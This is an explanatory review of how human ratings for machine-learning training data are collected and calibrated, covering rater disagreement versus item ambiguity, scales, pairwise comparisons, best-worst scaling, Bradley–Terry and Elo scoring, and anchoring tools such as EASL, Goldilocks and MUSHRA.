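# Calibrated human ratings for training data, and how to tell rater disagreement from item ambiguity

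## Why raters give the same item different scores

A human rating is a person's judgment of an item, such as an online comment, an image or a language model's answer. It may be a label, a number on a scale or a choice between two options, and developers use these ratings to train and test machine learning systems. When several people rate the same item, their ratings often differ. The raters may hold different views, be unsure, or read the scale differently, or someone may have made a mistake. Ratings are calibrated when the scale means the same thing across raters and sessions. Researchers who work on calibrated ratings try to remove the variation that carries no information and work out what causes the rest.

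### What the ratings are for

A labelled dataset pairs items with human judgments so that a model can learn to reproduce those judgments. Online platforms build toxicity filters by having raters score a sample of comments, then training a model on the scores to screen comments that no rater has read. Ratings also help rank models against each other. Chen, Weld and Zhang (2021) note in *Goldilocks* that people now judge translations, summaries, chatbot replies and search results directly, because automatic metrics begin to fail once models get good.

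Developers of language models also use human judgments in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) describes the usual procedure. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained language model on good example answers. Raters then read a prompt with two answers and record which they prefer. Developers use these choices to train a separate reward model, which scores an answer to a prompt with a single number. Training adjusts the reward model until preferred answers tend to score higher than rejected ones, and it can then score answers that no person has seen. Finally, developers train the language model to produce higher-scoring answers, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point.

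The reward model receives only the choice, so a rater who could barely decide and a rater with a firm view produce the same data. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk describe the assumption usually used to justify ignoring this difference: for any pair of answers, there is one stable probability that people prefer one of them, and everything else is noise that more labels will average out. Newer training methods rely more on rewards that a program can verify, but Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that human preferences remain central in safety training, personalization and evaluation.

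Teams mostly judge the quality of their ratings by checking whether the raters agree. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, reviewed 132 publications on annotation quality and interviewed ten researchers who had worked on annotation teams. Most of the ten had calculated agreement and tried to raise it, though several admitted that high agreement does not make the labels correct. Raters can all misread an instruction in the same way. Low agreement is at least as hard to interpret, because it can have quite different causes.

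### Where the scatter comes from

Item ambiguity means that an item leaves a single rater unsure. *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (2026) gives the example of a comment that contains a reclaimed slur, a word that the people it once insulted now use for themselves. Whether the comment is hate speech depends on who wrote it, but the rater sees only the text. Less charged material can be ambiguous too. In *Judgment Sieve*, Chen and Zhang (2023) asked people how similar two words are, but a word such as "bank" has several senses, and the word pair alone doesn't show which one is meant.

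On other items, raters disagree even though each is sure of their answer. Xu and Jurgens (2026) collect evidence of this kind of disagreement in *Beyond Consensus*, a survey of more than 110 works. Members of a community label gang-related language differently from academic annotators, and moral values predict judgments of offensiveness better than geography or cultural background does. Xu and Jurgens also warn against reading too much into group membership, because demographic attributes do not consistently explain raters' labels in less socially charged tasks, such as word similarity.

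Rater disagreement can account for much of the variation in scores, even in tasks that sound objective. In *Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanation* (2023), raters judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They could choose several labels but chose only one in 83% of responses. Much of the variation therefore lay between raters. Choosing one label is weak evidence of certainty, though, since a hesitant rater may do so out of habit.

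Raters may also agree about an item but use the scale differently. Suppose two people find a comment equally rude. One rates it 0.5, while the other reserves the upper half of the scale for threats and rates it 0.3. Raters may also interpret the wording of the task differently. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and another actionable. Each can apply their own reading consistently, so asking them again will not reveal the problem. If raters have only read the word differently, the developer should rewrite the question, whereas a difference in values might justify building a system that adapts to each user.

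A rating is an error if the rater would withdraw it on careful reflection. Ghafouri and colleagues found one rater who scored the same answer 47 one time and 1 another, on a scale that runs to 100. The answer repeated the user's prompt word for word, so the 1 looks right and the 47 looks like careless reading. Some crowdworkers cheat, but the people Harvey and colleagues interviewed talked more about fatigue and shortcuts, such as judging the sentiment of a text by its keywords. Chen and Zhang observe that crowdsourcing research has historically attributed most variation in ratings to error and tried to reduce it through better training, selection and pay. Those measures don't reduce disagreement over a comment that careful people see differently.

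The same rater may also label an item differently at different times. In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023) had 16 crowdworkers label 50 items in each of four language tasks and repeat the work two weeks later. The workers gave the same label 74.2% of the time, and the most consistent worker did so 81.5% of the time. The researchers had picked items on which earlier raters disagreed, so workers might be more consistent on ordinary items.

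Raters can change their judgments even on material they know well. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared two answers to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT, where one answer drew on their personal details. Ten of them repeated a total of 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same answer in 68.0% of cases. The rate was 73.9% when they had first called one answer "much better" and 58.6% when they had called it "slightly better". The samples are small (the lower rate is 17 of 29), but the difference is consistent with weak preferences being more likely to flip.

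Instability overlaps with the other causes. A rater who finds an item ambiguous may give it a different score each time without making a mistake or changing their mind. Sometimes the rater may have no view to measure. Ghafouri and colleagues report that one rater scored an exchange consisting of "Hello" and a stock greeting 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. According to Xu and Jurgens, fatigue and item order also affect responses during a session. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that stressful working conditions could push many raters in the same direction, in which case averaging would not cancel the effect. They have a plan to test this hypothesis but no results yet.

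*CrowdTruth 2.0* (Dumitrache, Inel and colleagues, 2018), an early attempt to score workers, items and labels together, designed its measures to keep poor work from making an item look ambiguous and an ambiguous item from making a worker look poor. In practice, people still confuse the two. Harvey and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which annotation managers treated low agreement as error, rejected the work of large numbers of raters and declined to pay them, although disagreement that widespread more likely came from unclear instructions or items that lacked information.

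### Two comments with the same scores

In an invented example, three raters score two comments for toxicity, from 0 (not toxic at all) to 1 (extremely toxic). Both comments receive 0.15, 0.50 and 0.85. Now suppose each rater also gives a range rating, which is the whole span of scores they would accept.

| Rater | Score on A | Would accept on A | Score on B | Would accept on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
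| 1 | 0.15 | 0.10 to 0.90 | 0.15 | 0.10 to 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.10 to 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.45 to 0.55 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.10 to 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.80 to 0.90 |

The single scores for the two comments have the same average, 0.50, and the same standard deviation, 0.35. No statistic that uses only those six numbers can distinguish the comments. Comment A is a case of item ambiguity, because every rater would have accepted all three scores. Comment B is a case of rater disagreement, because each rater rejects the scores the other two gave. Chen and colleagues make the general point that a rating scale with room for only one precise placement forces raters to turn their doubt into a number, which mixes that doubt with the differences between people.

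All three raters would accept the average score of 0.50 for comment A, although they would accept many other scores too. For comment B, 0.50 is rater 2's opinion, and the other two raters would call it wrong. A model trained on 0.50 for both comments learns that both are moderately toxic, but no rater has clearly said this about A and only rater 2 believes it about B. Better training targets would represent wide uncertainty for A and a three-way split for B.

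More context can help with comment A but not comment B. Comment A might be a short reply containing a slur, which the raters saw without the author's name or the post it answers. Their ranges may shrink if they see the thread. If the raters of comment B have already read the thread and are sure of their scores, it won't settle their disagreement. They would have to agree on a rule about what counts as toxic, or the dataset would have to keep all three answers. Hiring a hundred more raters would show how many people hold each view of B, which may be worth knowing, but for A it would mostly add arbitrary picks from the same wide range.

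When Chen and Zhang showed raters the parent comment in a toxicity task, or example sentences in the word similarity task, average ambiguity fell in both. Average disagreement did not fall in either task. It rose slightly, but not by enough to meet their threshold for significance.

The ranges show that the three raters of comment B are sure of their scores and that those scores are far apart. The raters may have different views of the comment, or they may read the scale differently, and the ranges would look the same in either case.

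### Aleatoric and epistemic

Researchers often describe such differences as aleatoric or epistemic, two terms from statistics, but they disagree about which differences each term covers. Aleatoric uncertainty is randomness that remains however much one learns, while epistemic uncertainty comes from not knowing enough. Chen and colleagues call ambiguity inherent in the item aleatoric and disagreement about its placement epistemic, so they would class the differences over comment A as aleatoric and those over comment B as epistemic.

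Some reward-learning papers of 2026 distinguish aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty differently. In *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, Singha (2026) calls the variance of several raters' scores aleatoric (the experiments use simulated raters) and the spread among the learning system's own value estimates epistemic. Comments A and B both have a variance of 0.1225, so they are equally aleatoric by Singha's formula. *RewardUQ* (2026) also counts randomness in preference labels as aleatoric and reserves "epistemic" for what the reward model does not know. Outside reward modeling, *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) uses labels of annotator disagreement to train a model to estimate its aleatoric uncertainty.

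Both usages are reasonable for the people who adopt them. Someone who fits a model to finished labels sees the spread between raters as a property of the data, and more labels of the same kind won't remove it. Someone who runs the rating task can talk to the raters or rewrite the instructions, so they see disagreement as something they might be able to reduce.

A deeper objection is that the line between reducible and irreducible uncertainty moves as knowledge grows. Chen and Zhang, who co-wrote *Goldilocks*, chose not to adopt the terms "aleatoric" and "epistemic" unchanged in their 2023 paper, and they mention the criticism that seemingly irreducible uncertainty may come from an undiscovered factor. Comment A's ambiguity, for example, counts as irreducible only until somebody opens the thread. Hüllermeier and Waegeman's *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019), a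 standard survey, accepts the general point that adding features to an item's description may turn aleatoric uncertainty into epistemic uncertainty.

Others object that the terms "aleatoric" and "epistemic" tie the source of uncertainty to whether it can be reduced, though one doesn't always determine the other. *Uncertainty in Natural Language Generation* (2023) gives the example of annotation guidelines, which affect how much people's answers vary. That variation is in the data, so by the usual definition it should be irreducible, yet a better guideline reduces it. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) disputes the other half of the definition with cases where no amount of data from the same source can supply the missing knowledge, but a single observation from another source can. *Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents* (2025) shows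 that one school classes the error from using the wrong type of model as aleatoric, while another classes it as epistemic.

"Item ambiguity" and "rater disagreement" describe only where the uncertainty is, not whether it can be reduced. Ambiguity is uncertainty within each rater's own judgment, while disagreement appears when raters are compared. Papers can use these terms differently. Harvey and colleagues use "ambiguity" for unclear instructions and "impossibility" for items that do not contain enough information, so they would call comment A, seen without its thread, a case of impossibility.

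## Scores, comparisons and mixtures of the two

Raters can score each item on a scale (an absolute rating) or judge items against each other (a comparative rating). Absolute ratings are cheap and easy to interpret, but raters may interpret the scale differently. Comparisons need no scale, so raters who would use one differently can still agree. But comparisons cost more and show only how items compare with each other, so some methods combine the two.

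### Rating one item at a time

In the most familiar format, the rater sees one item and a row of labelled levels, such as seven options from "strongly negative" to "strongly positive". People often call any such row a Likert scale, after Rensis Likert, who in 1932 proposed levels of agreement with a statement. The dataset records each rating as a whole number, and developers usually average the ratings from several raters.

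Averaging treats the levels as evenly spaced, which they may not be. Han, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Baby Bear*, note that the step from "slightly negative" to "moderately negative" may differ in size from the one between "moderately" and "strongly". A rater whose opinion falls between two levels has to round it. Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017), in *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales*, note that raters often favour one region of the scale, such as the middle. They also had crowdworkers rate 180 words and phrases twice on a nine-point scale, from a few minutes to a few days apart. The second rating differed from the first in 37% of cases, by 1.27 points on average.

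A slider removes most of the rounding. The rater drags a handle along a line, and the software records its position, usually from 0 to 100. But raters may stop short of the position they have in mind, which pulls their answers toward the handle's starting point. A rater who means 70 but drags the handle only nine tenths of the way there from 20 will record 65. *Measuring the Unmeasurable?* (2025) deals with this by starting each handle at a random position, then estimating how strongly each person's answers follow the starting points and correcting for it. Another remedy is the original visual analog scale, a blank line on which the rater marks a point.

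Finer scales help only if raters can use the extra steps. Sun, Schmidt and Henry (2025), in *Don't Let Your Likert Scales Grow Up To Be Visual Analog Scales*, simulated people with known true scores, added noise to each score and sorted the results into anywhere from 2 to 100 categories. With constant noise, adding categories made the ratings more reliable up to a plateau, but when the noise grew with the number of categories, reliability peaked and then fell. Sun and colleagues consider growing noise more realistic because few people can reliably tell a 63 from a 64. The simulation cannot show how fast the noise grows for real raters, so it does not determine how many levels a task should have.

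### Comparing items

In a pairwise comparison, the rater sees two items and picks the one that is better, more toxic or higher on some other quality, and the dataset records the choice. Comparisons remove the scatter that comes from raters using a scale differently. Two raters may give an insult different toxicity scores but still agree that a threat is more toxic. They may choose differently, though, if they disagree about what makes a comment toxic.

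Comparing every item with every other takes many more tasks than rating each item on its own. For 10 items, each rater would give 10 absolute ratings or make 10 × 9 / 2 = 45 comparisons. For 1,000 items, the numbers are 1,000 and 499,500.

| Format | What the rater does | What the dataset records | Tasks for ten items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled levels | Picks a level for one item | A whole number | 10 |
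| Slider | Positions a handle for one item | A number, usually 0 to 100 | 10 |
| Pairwise comparison | Picks one of two items, or a tie if the task allows it | A winner or a tie | 45 |
| Best-worst scaling | Picks the highest and lowest of four items | Two choices, which order five of the six pairs | 15 to 20 |

In practice, researchers compare only a sample of the pairs. *Crowdsourcing subjective annotations using pairwise comparisons reduces bias and error* (Narimanzadeh, Badie-Modiri and colleagues, 2023) found that the number of random comparisons needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to N log N, where N is the number of items. Going from 10 items to 1,000 therefore multiplies the number of comparisons by 300, whereas comparing every pair would multiply it by 11,100.

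A forced choice between two items also hides whether the rater saw any difference. Many tasks therefore allow ties, but raters use them unevenly. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a benchmark for models that judge other models' answers, reports that people called two answers equally natural 2.5% of the time in Hindi and 95.1% of the time in French. Some of that gap may reflect real differences between the answers, but probably not all of it.

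A draw does not always mean that the rater was unsure. In *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied votes from Chatbot Arena, where users compare answers from two anonymous models. Between 30% and 40% of the votes were draws. A language model graded 3,000 of the users' queries for difficulty and subjectivity, and draws were 37% more likely on the easiest queries and 35% more likely on the most objective ones. If both models answer a simple sum correctly, for example, a user can confidently call a draw.

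Tang and colleagues found that draws had little to do with how close the two models' overall ratings were. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) reports that, across pairs of models in Chatbot Arena data, ties were more common when the models were closely matched (a correlation of −0.575 between tie rate and winning margin). These results seem to conflict but may be compatible, because the correlation compares averages over at least 200 decisive votes per pair, and a tendency that is clear in averages can be too weak to predict a single vote.

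Best-worst scaling gets more information from each task. The rater usually sees four items and picks the highest and the lowest. *WASSA-2017 Shared Task on Emotion Intensity* (2017) gives the example of items A, B, C and D, with A chosen as best and D as worst. Those two choices show that A ranks above the other three and that B and C rank above D. Only the order of B and C remains unknown. An item's score is the percentage of times raters chose it as best minus the percentage of times they chose it as worst.

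Kiritchenko and Mohammad compared best-worst scaling with a nine-point rating scale on 3,207 English words and phrases. With each method, they collected about 64,000 judgments of how positive or negative the terms were. They then split each set of judgments randomly in half, computed scores from each half and correlated the two rankings. The correlation was 0.98 for best-worst scaling and 0.95 for the rating scale. For positive phrases containing a negation, such as "nothing wrong", it was 0.79 for best-worst scaling and 0.17 for the rating scale.

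Best-worst scaling matched the rating scale's 0.95 with 30% as many judgments, but it may not save time. Each best-worst judgment involves reading four items and making two choices, and Han and colleagues cite an earlier finding that best-worst tasks take about 4.5 times as long as picking a category. If that ratio held here, the best-worst judgments would take about 35% more time in total than the ratings.

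### Turning comparisons into scores

A list of winners is awkward to train on, so researchers usually convert it into a score for each item. The oldest method comes from the psychologist Louis Thurstone, who proposed it in 1927. In a common version of the model, a rater's impression of an item varies around the item's true score, following a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. The rater picks whichever item makes the stronger impression at that moment. If items A and B have true scores a and b, then

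P(A beats B) = Φ((a − b) / (√2 σ)),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. The Bradley–Terry model, from 1952, replaces the normal curve with a logistic one:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a)).

Items with equal scores each win half the time. An item that scores one point higher wins 73% of the time, and one that scores two points higher wins 88%. Fitting either model means finding the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. The formula behind these percentages later became the usual basis for training reward models. Elo, a rating system from chess, also predicts each result from the difference in scores, then adjusts both scores after the result. An upset changes them more than an expected win does.

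Ties need an extra rule. Analysts may drop them, count each as half a win for both sides or add a parameter to the model. Sakaguchi and Van Durme (2018), in *Efficient Online Scalar Annotation with Bounded Support*, use an extension of Bradley–Terry from 1967 in which

P(A beats B) = e^a / (e^a + θe^b).

Ties never happen when θ is 1, and two equal items tie a third of the time when θ is 2. Using a single θ for everyone assumes that all raters call ties equally readily, which is doubtful given how unevenly they use them. Ties can also make the scores worse. *Confidence and Stability of Global and Pairwise Scores in NLP Evaluation* (2025) reports that Bradley–Terry rankings did poorly when a large share of comparisons were ties. Leaving ties out of the score updates improved Tang and colleagues' predictions of later votes by 0.5% to 3.0% on average, depending on the rating system.

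Scores converted from comparisons cannot show how toxic a comment is on an absolute scale, because the raters only compared comments with each other. Both formulas depend only on the difference a − b, so adding 100 to every score does not change their results. If ten comments are all harmless, one of them still comes out as the most toxic, and its score looks just like the top score in a set of ten threats. A developer who needs to know whether a comment is toxic enough to remove needs another source of information. The gaps between scores also depend on the model's assumptions about how score differences affect raters' choices.

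### EASL

Sakaguchi and Van Durme designed EASL (Efficient Annotation of Scalar Labels) in 2018 to keep the absolute scale while giving raters something to compare with. The rater scores five items on one screen, and the algorithm tries to put similar items together. It represents each item by a beta distribution, a curve over the range from 0 to 1 whose shape depends on two numbers, α and β. The procedure runs in rounds:

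1. Start every item at α = 1 and β = 1, which makes all scores equally likely.
2. Pick the fifth of the items whose distributions have the highest variance.
3. For each of these, draw four companions at random, favouring items whose current scores are close to its own.
4. Have a rater score the five items together, and rescale each score s to lie between 0 and 1.
5. Add s to the item's α and 1 − s to its β, then begin the next round.

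EASL uses the peak of the curve, (α − 1) / (α + β − 2), as the item's score. With the starting values above, this is just the average of the ratings. Any gain over ordinary sliders must therefore come from which items are chosen for rating and which items raters see together.

Sakaguchi and Van Durme tested EASL with crowdworkers on three tasks. When workers judged how common 150 verbs are, two rounds of EASL ranked the verbs about as accurately as three ordinary slider ratings per verb. When they placed 150 political statements between conservative and liberal, four EASL ratings per statement were as accurate as six slider ratings. EASL also needed fewer ratings than ordinary sliders to reproduce the official ranking of ten translation systems.

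In the political task, a purely comparative version of EASL ranked the statements well but squeezed their scores towards the middle of the scale, which ran from 0 (very conservative) to 100 (very liberal). Earlier raters had given "democrats are corrupt" an average of 0. EASL put it at 7.4 and ordinary sliders at 7.1, but the comparative version put it at 29.9.

EASL has limits that later methods tried to address. Chen and colleagues object that it doesn't require raters to compare items, since they can set each of the five sliders without looking at the others. The items shown together also change from screen to screen, so raters have no fixed reference point such as example anchors provide.

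The variance in EASL does not measure how much the raters differed, because it depends only on how many ratings an item has and on their average. Ratings of 0.15, 0.50 and 0.85 produce α = 2.5 and β = 2.5, and so do three ratings of 0.50. The algorithm uses the variance to help choose where to collect more ratings.

### Studies that compare the formats

The most closely matched comparison of scores and pairwise choices is in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026). Fifteen experts judged 150 Chinese paintings in three categories, with five experts per category. They first scored each painting from 1 to 5 on qualities such as composition and coloration. After two days' rest, they compared pairs of the same paintings, with ties allowed, covering about half of all possible pairs in each category.

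The experts agreed more closely when comparing paintings than when scoring them. Kendall's W, which is 1 when all raters produce the same ranking, averaged 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for scores. Zhao and colleagues also converted each expert's scores into the pairwise results those scores implied. All five experts agreed on 42.4% of pairs when they compared the paintings directly, against 28.7% for the converted scores. Some of that second gap may arise because a five-point scale gives many paintings the same score.

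The experts' average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and the share of their scores at the extremes (1 or 5) ranged from 10% to 81%. They differed this much even though they could consult reference paintings for each score level throughout. The three panels judged different paintings, which could account for part of the spread, but every category contained a mix of good, medium and poor work. In the comparisons, the experts also differed in how often they called a tie, from never for some to 25.7% of the time for one.

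The comparisons produced higher agreement but took about 108 expert-hours, while the scores took about 7. Zhao and colleagues report that comparisons kept their advantage even when the number of judgments was equal, so the extra data does not explain it. They then combined the formats, taking the order of the paintings from the comparisons and fixing the 1-to-5 scale with paintings whose scores the experts agreed on. Two scoring models fitted this way ordered 98.5% of pairs identically.

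Professional translators showed a smaller benefit. In *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, Song, Riley and colleagues (2025) had the same three translators judge each text in three ways: marking errors in one translation at a time, marking errors in two translations side by side, and saying which of two translations was better. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement.

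| Languages | One at a time | Errors, side by side | Which is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese to English | 0.218 | 0.251 | 0.238 |
| English to German | 0.235 | 0.359 | 0.240 |

Picking the better of two translations barely raised agreement, though Song and colleagues estimate that it cost about a third less than marking errors one translation at a time. Agreement was highest in both language pairs when translators saw two translations side by side and still marked the errors in each. When both translations contained the same error, seeing them together raised the rate at which translators marked it the same way from 27% to 68% for Chinese to English and from 45% to 79% for English to German.

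Agreement figures also depend heavily on which pairs the raters see. In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026), eight people compared how well captions fitted their images and agreed 95% of the time, partly because many pairs contained captions of very different quality. Song and colleagues deliberately chose translation systems of similar quality, so their low agreement does not mean their raters were worse.

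Narimanzadeh and colleagues measured accuracy instead of agreement. They simulated 100 raters and 512 items with known true scores, and used two methods to classify each item as above or below average. One method took a majority vote of three yes-or-no labels per item. The other used random pairwise comparisons with Elo scores. Comparisons did better as the raters' thresholds for saying "yes" varied more. When raters perceived the items differently or some answered at random, the two methods performed about equally with equal numbers of tasks, and comparisons were more accurate when there were more of them.

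The simulation favours comparisons in two ways. Comparisons don't depend on raters' personal thresholds, so they were bound to gain when thresholds varied. The correct cutoff was also the average item, which is where Elo scores naturally divide a set. On a real platform where 5% of comments are toxic, calling every above-average comment toxic would mislabel many harmless ones. Narimanzadeh and colleagues also collected real comparisons of 41 Twitter conversations, but used them to study how many comparisons are needed, not to test accuracy against majority voting.

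Han and colleagues found that simple sliders can be good enough. They collected ten ratings for each of 100 product reviews in several formats, including a seven-point scale, a slider and a blank line. Their benchmark was iterated best-worst scaling, which uses repeated best-worst choices to sort the reviews into 27 ordered groups. The slider took the least time, and a single slider rating matched the benchmark more closely than a single rating in the other formats. Averages of ten ratings correlated with the reviewers' own star ratings at 0.881 for both the slider and the seven-point scale, and at 0.877 for the blank line.

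Raters agreed less on the blank line than on the slider (an intraclass correlation of 0.64 against 0.74), although the blank line has no starting position to bias them. A common starting point may pull answers together, which would raise agreement without improving accuracy. The task matters more than these differences in format. When raters used the same slider to judge replies in a conversation, their scores correlated at only about 0.3. A good conversational reply is harder to define than a positive product review.

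Scores and comparisons can also give different results for the same items. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, had people rate language model answers from 1 to 7 and, separately, compare pairs of the same answers with ties allowed. The two formats gave different results for about 59% of 500 pairs. Most of these mismatches were a tie in one format and a winner in the other. The formats gave opposite winners in 14.2% of all pairs, or about a third of the pairs where both gave a winner.

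Part of this may be ordinary inconsistency, since people also change their preferences when they repeat the same comparison. But Bansal and colleagues found cases where the format seemed to change what people valued. In one case, people who compared two answers preferred the denser one and found the other dull, while people who scored the answers separately marked the denser one down for not following the instructions.

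### Unsure raters in each format

None of these formats separates item ambiguity from rater disagreement. A slider forces an unsure rater to pick a point, so comments A and B in the earlier example got the same three scores (0.15, 0.50 and 0.85), even though the raters were unsure about A and sure about B.

Now suppose the raters compare each comment with a third, comment C, which they all confidently place at 0.50. If they must choose the more toxic comment, their choices between A and C are close to arbitrary. Between B and C, rater 1 picks C, rater 3 picks B and rater 2 could pick either. With many raters like these, A and B would each win about half their comparisons with C, and Bradley–Terry would give all three comments the same score. Other win rates are ambiguous in the same way. If A beats another comment 73% of the time, that could mean that 73% of raters always choose A or that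 every rater chooses it 73% of the time.

Allowing ties helps somewhat. All three raters might call a tie between A and C, while B would get one win, one loss and one tie against C. But the dataset records all ties identically, even though rater 2 calls a tie because B and C seem equally toxic, while the ties between A and C come from doubt.

A tie also shows ambiguity only about that pair. The raters of comment A can't say whether it is more toxic than C, but they would all rank it below a threat that they place at 0.95, because none of them would score A above 0.90. Chen and colleagues observe that comparisons measure ambiguity only indirectly, by how many items a rater can't tell apart. To find how far a rater's uncertainty about A extends, a researcher would have to ask the rater to compare A with items all along the scale and see where the ties stop. In a set of ten comments, that could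 take nine comparisons for A alone.

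## Anchoring a scale with rated examples

An anchor is a description or a rated example that marks a point on a scale. Most scales use only descriptions, such as "somewhat toxic". Goldilocks, a rating tool that Chen and colleagues designed, adds examples that people have already rated, so raters can compare a new item with others all along the scale without dozens of separate tasks. A rater who sees a mild insult at 0.4 and a threat at 0.9 can place a new comment between them without deciding what "somewhat" means.

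### How Goldilocks builds the scale

The rater sees one item and a slider. Five to seven examples sit below the slider, spread as widely as possible, and give a rough idea of where the item belongs. As the rater moves the handle, the software shows the nearest lower-rated and higher-rated examples beside the item. If the item is slightly worse than the example at 0.60 and much milder than the one at 0.70, the handle belongs at about 0.62.

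Unlike EASL, Goldilocks starts all raters with the same examples. Each item a rater finishes then becomes another anchor for the rest of that rater's session, so the raters' scales diverge a little.

Someone has to place the first examples, or seeds, before any rated items exist. Chen and colleagues call this the cold start:

1. The software draws random items from the dataset.
2. The person setting up the scale drops some and draws others until the set is large enough and the items differ as much as possible.
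3. The person places all the items on one scale by comparing them with each other, and can move any of them again.

Several crowdworkers can separately place the seed examples on the scale, and the researchers then combine their placements. An expert or the requester (whoever commissions the ratings) can also place the seeds alone. Raters can later take the seeds off the scale and rate them again like any other item.

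The full tool collects a lower and an upper bound, but Chen and colleagues used single scores in their first two studies to test the anchors separately.

### Agreement between raters

In Study 1, crowdworkers judged how toxic 100 Wikipedia comments were, how filling the food in 80 photos looked and how old the people in 100 portraits were. Some workers had a slider with seven text levels, while others had seven examples instead of text. Ten workers rated each item in each condition. Chen and colleagues measured disagreement on a scale from 0 to 1 using the standard error, which is the standard deviation of the ten ratings divided by √10.

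| Task | Text levels | Rated examples | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 0.0735 | 0.0638 | −13% |
| How filling the food looks | 0.0637 | 0.0555 | −13% |
| Age | 0.0277 | 0.0444 | +61% |

All three changes were statistically significant. Multiplying by √10 gives the typical spread between raters, which fell from 0.23 to 0.20 for toxicity. For age, the spread rose from 0.09 to 0.14, or from about five years to eight on a scale of 0 to 60.

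Workers with examples used slightly more of the scale for toxicity and food, so the gains here did not come from bunching scores together, which can make raters seem to agree more. For age, workers with examples used less of the scale but still disagreed more.

Chen and colleagues conclude that examples help mostly where people lack a shared understanding of the scale. People have no common idea of what a toxicity score of 0.4 means, for example, though they do know what an age of 40 means. Chen and colleagues also suggest that workers hesitated to use the top of the age scale because they couldn't tell exactly how old the older people in the example photos were.

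The explanation is plausible, but three tasks are few to base a general rule on. The age result also doesn't show that adding photos to an age scale makes ratings worse, because the photos replaced the numbers. A worker who thought someone was about 40 had to work out where 40 fell on the scale. The researchers also picked one random photo for each age level and placed it at the person's true age, so a 50-year-old who looked 35 could have misled workers. Chen and colleagues responded by putting both text and examples in the full tool. Study 1 had no group with both, so it cannot show whether the combination works better than text alone.

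### Agreement and accuracy

Study 1 measured how close the raters' answers were to each other. Chen and colleagues could also have checked accuracy on the portrait task, because that dataset includes true ages, but they did not report it. *Anchoring Vignettes* (2009), a guide for survey researchers, calls outside evidence such as these ages an external anchor. Medical tests, one of its examples, can check what people report about their own health, but no such record exists for toxicity.

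Anchors can raise agreement without making ratings more accurate. Suppose the initial anchors include a mild insult rated 0.8, although most people would rate it 0.4. Raters who follow the anchors will agree closely, scoring similar insults at about 0.8. Hiring more raters won't correct the error, because they will follow the same anchors.

Audio researchers do something similar in a listening test called MUSHRA. The official description is *Method for the subjective assessment of intermediate quality level of audio systems* (2015), from the ITU, the UN agency for telecommunications. Listeners hear a high-quality recording that they know is the reference, then score unlabelled versions from 0 to 100. These include the output of each system under test, the reference again, and two deliberately degraded anchors. Analysts exclude any listener who scores the hidden reference below 90 on more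 than 15% of the test items.

That rule catches careless listeners as long as the reference is the best version. ITU designed the test for systems that noticeably degrade a recording, so the assumption was safe. Synthetic speech can sound as good as a human speaker, so the assumption may not hold for it.

In *Rethinking MUSHRA*, Varadhan, Gulati and colleagues (2024) collected 246,000 ratings from 492 listeners in Hindi and Tamil. In the standard MUSHRA test, the human recordings averaged 84.2 in Hindi and 85.2 in Tamil, while the best synthetic voices averaged 67.7 and 71.4. The researchers also had 15 listeners per language compare each voice with the human recording on a scale from −3 to +3, without knowing which was which. Listeners found the same Hindi voice about as good as the human (−0.10) and the same Tamil voice slightly better (+0.24).

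Varadhan and colleagues attribute the gap to listeners marking down natural-sounding speech that differs from the named reference, for example in intonation. ITU's exclusion rule could make this worse by removing listeners who think the human recording is merely good. Varadhan and colleagues propose not telling listeners which recording is the reference. They also tried a scoresheet on which listeners mark mispronunciations, unnatural pauses and other faults before working out a score. The scoresheet reduced the variance between listeners but took longer.

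Degraded anchors can also receive unexpected scores. The anchor in the Hindi test averaged 70.8, above all three synthetic voices, while a different anchor in the Tamil test averaged 20.1. The ITU warns that anchors can affect the results and says experimenters should not use extra anchors to rescale scores from one test to another.

### Consistency within a session

In Study 2, Chen and colleagues tested whether raters repeat their own scores more closely when they can see their earlier ratings. Workers rated 20 items, and the 10th and 20th were repeats of the first. Everyone had three seeds as anchors. One group also saw their own earlier ratings, except those of the repeated item, so that they could not copy their previous scores for it.

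The researchers divided the size of the second change in a worker's score by the size of the first. For example, scores of 0.50, 0.70 and 0.65 give changes of 0.20 and 0.05, and a ratio of 0.25. A ratio below 1 means the worker's score was settling. In the toxicity task, the scores of workers in both groups settled significantly during the session. Seeing their own ratings had no significant effect on the ratio in any of the three tasks.

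Chen and colleagues then looked at the 30% of sessions with the largest first change, where workers had the most room to improve. For food, the median ratio was 0.08 for workers who saw their own ratings and 0.26 for those who didn't. For toxicity, the medians were 0.19 and 0.31. With only 12 to 15 sessions in each group, they could not claim significance.

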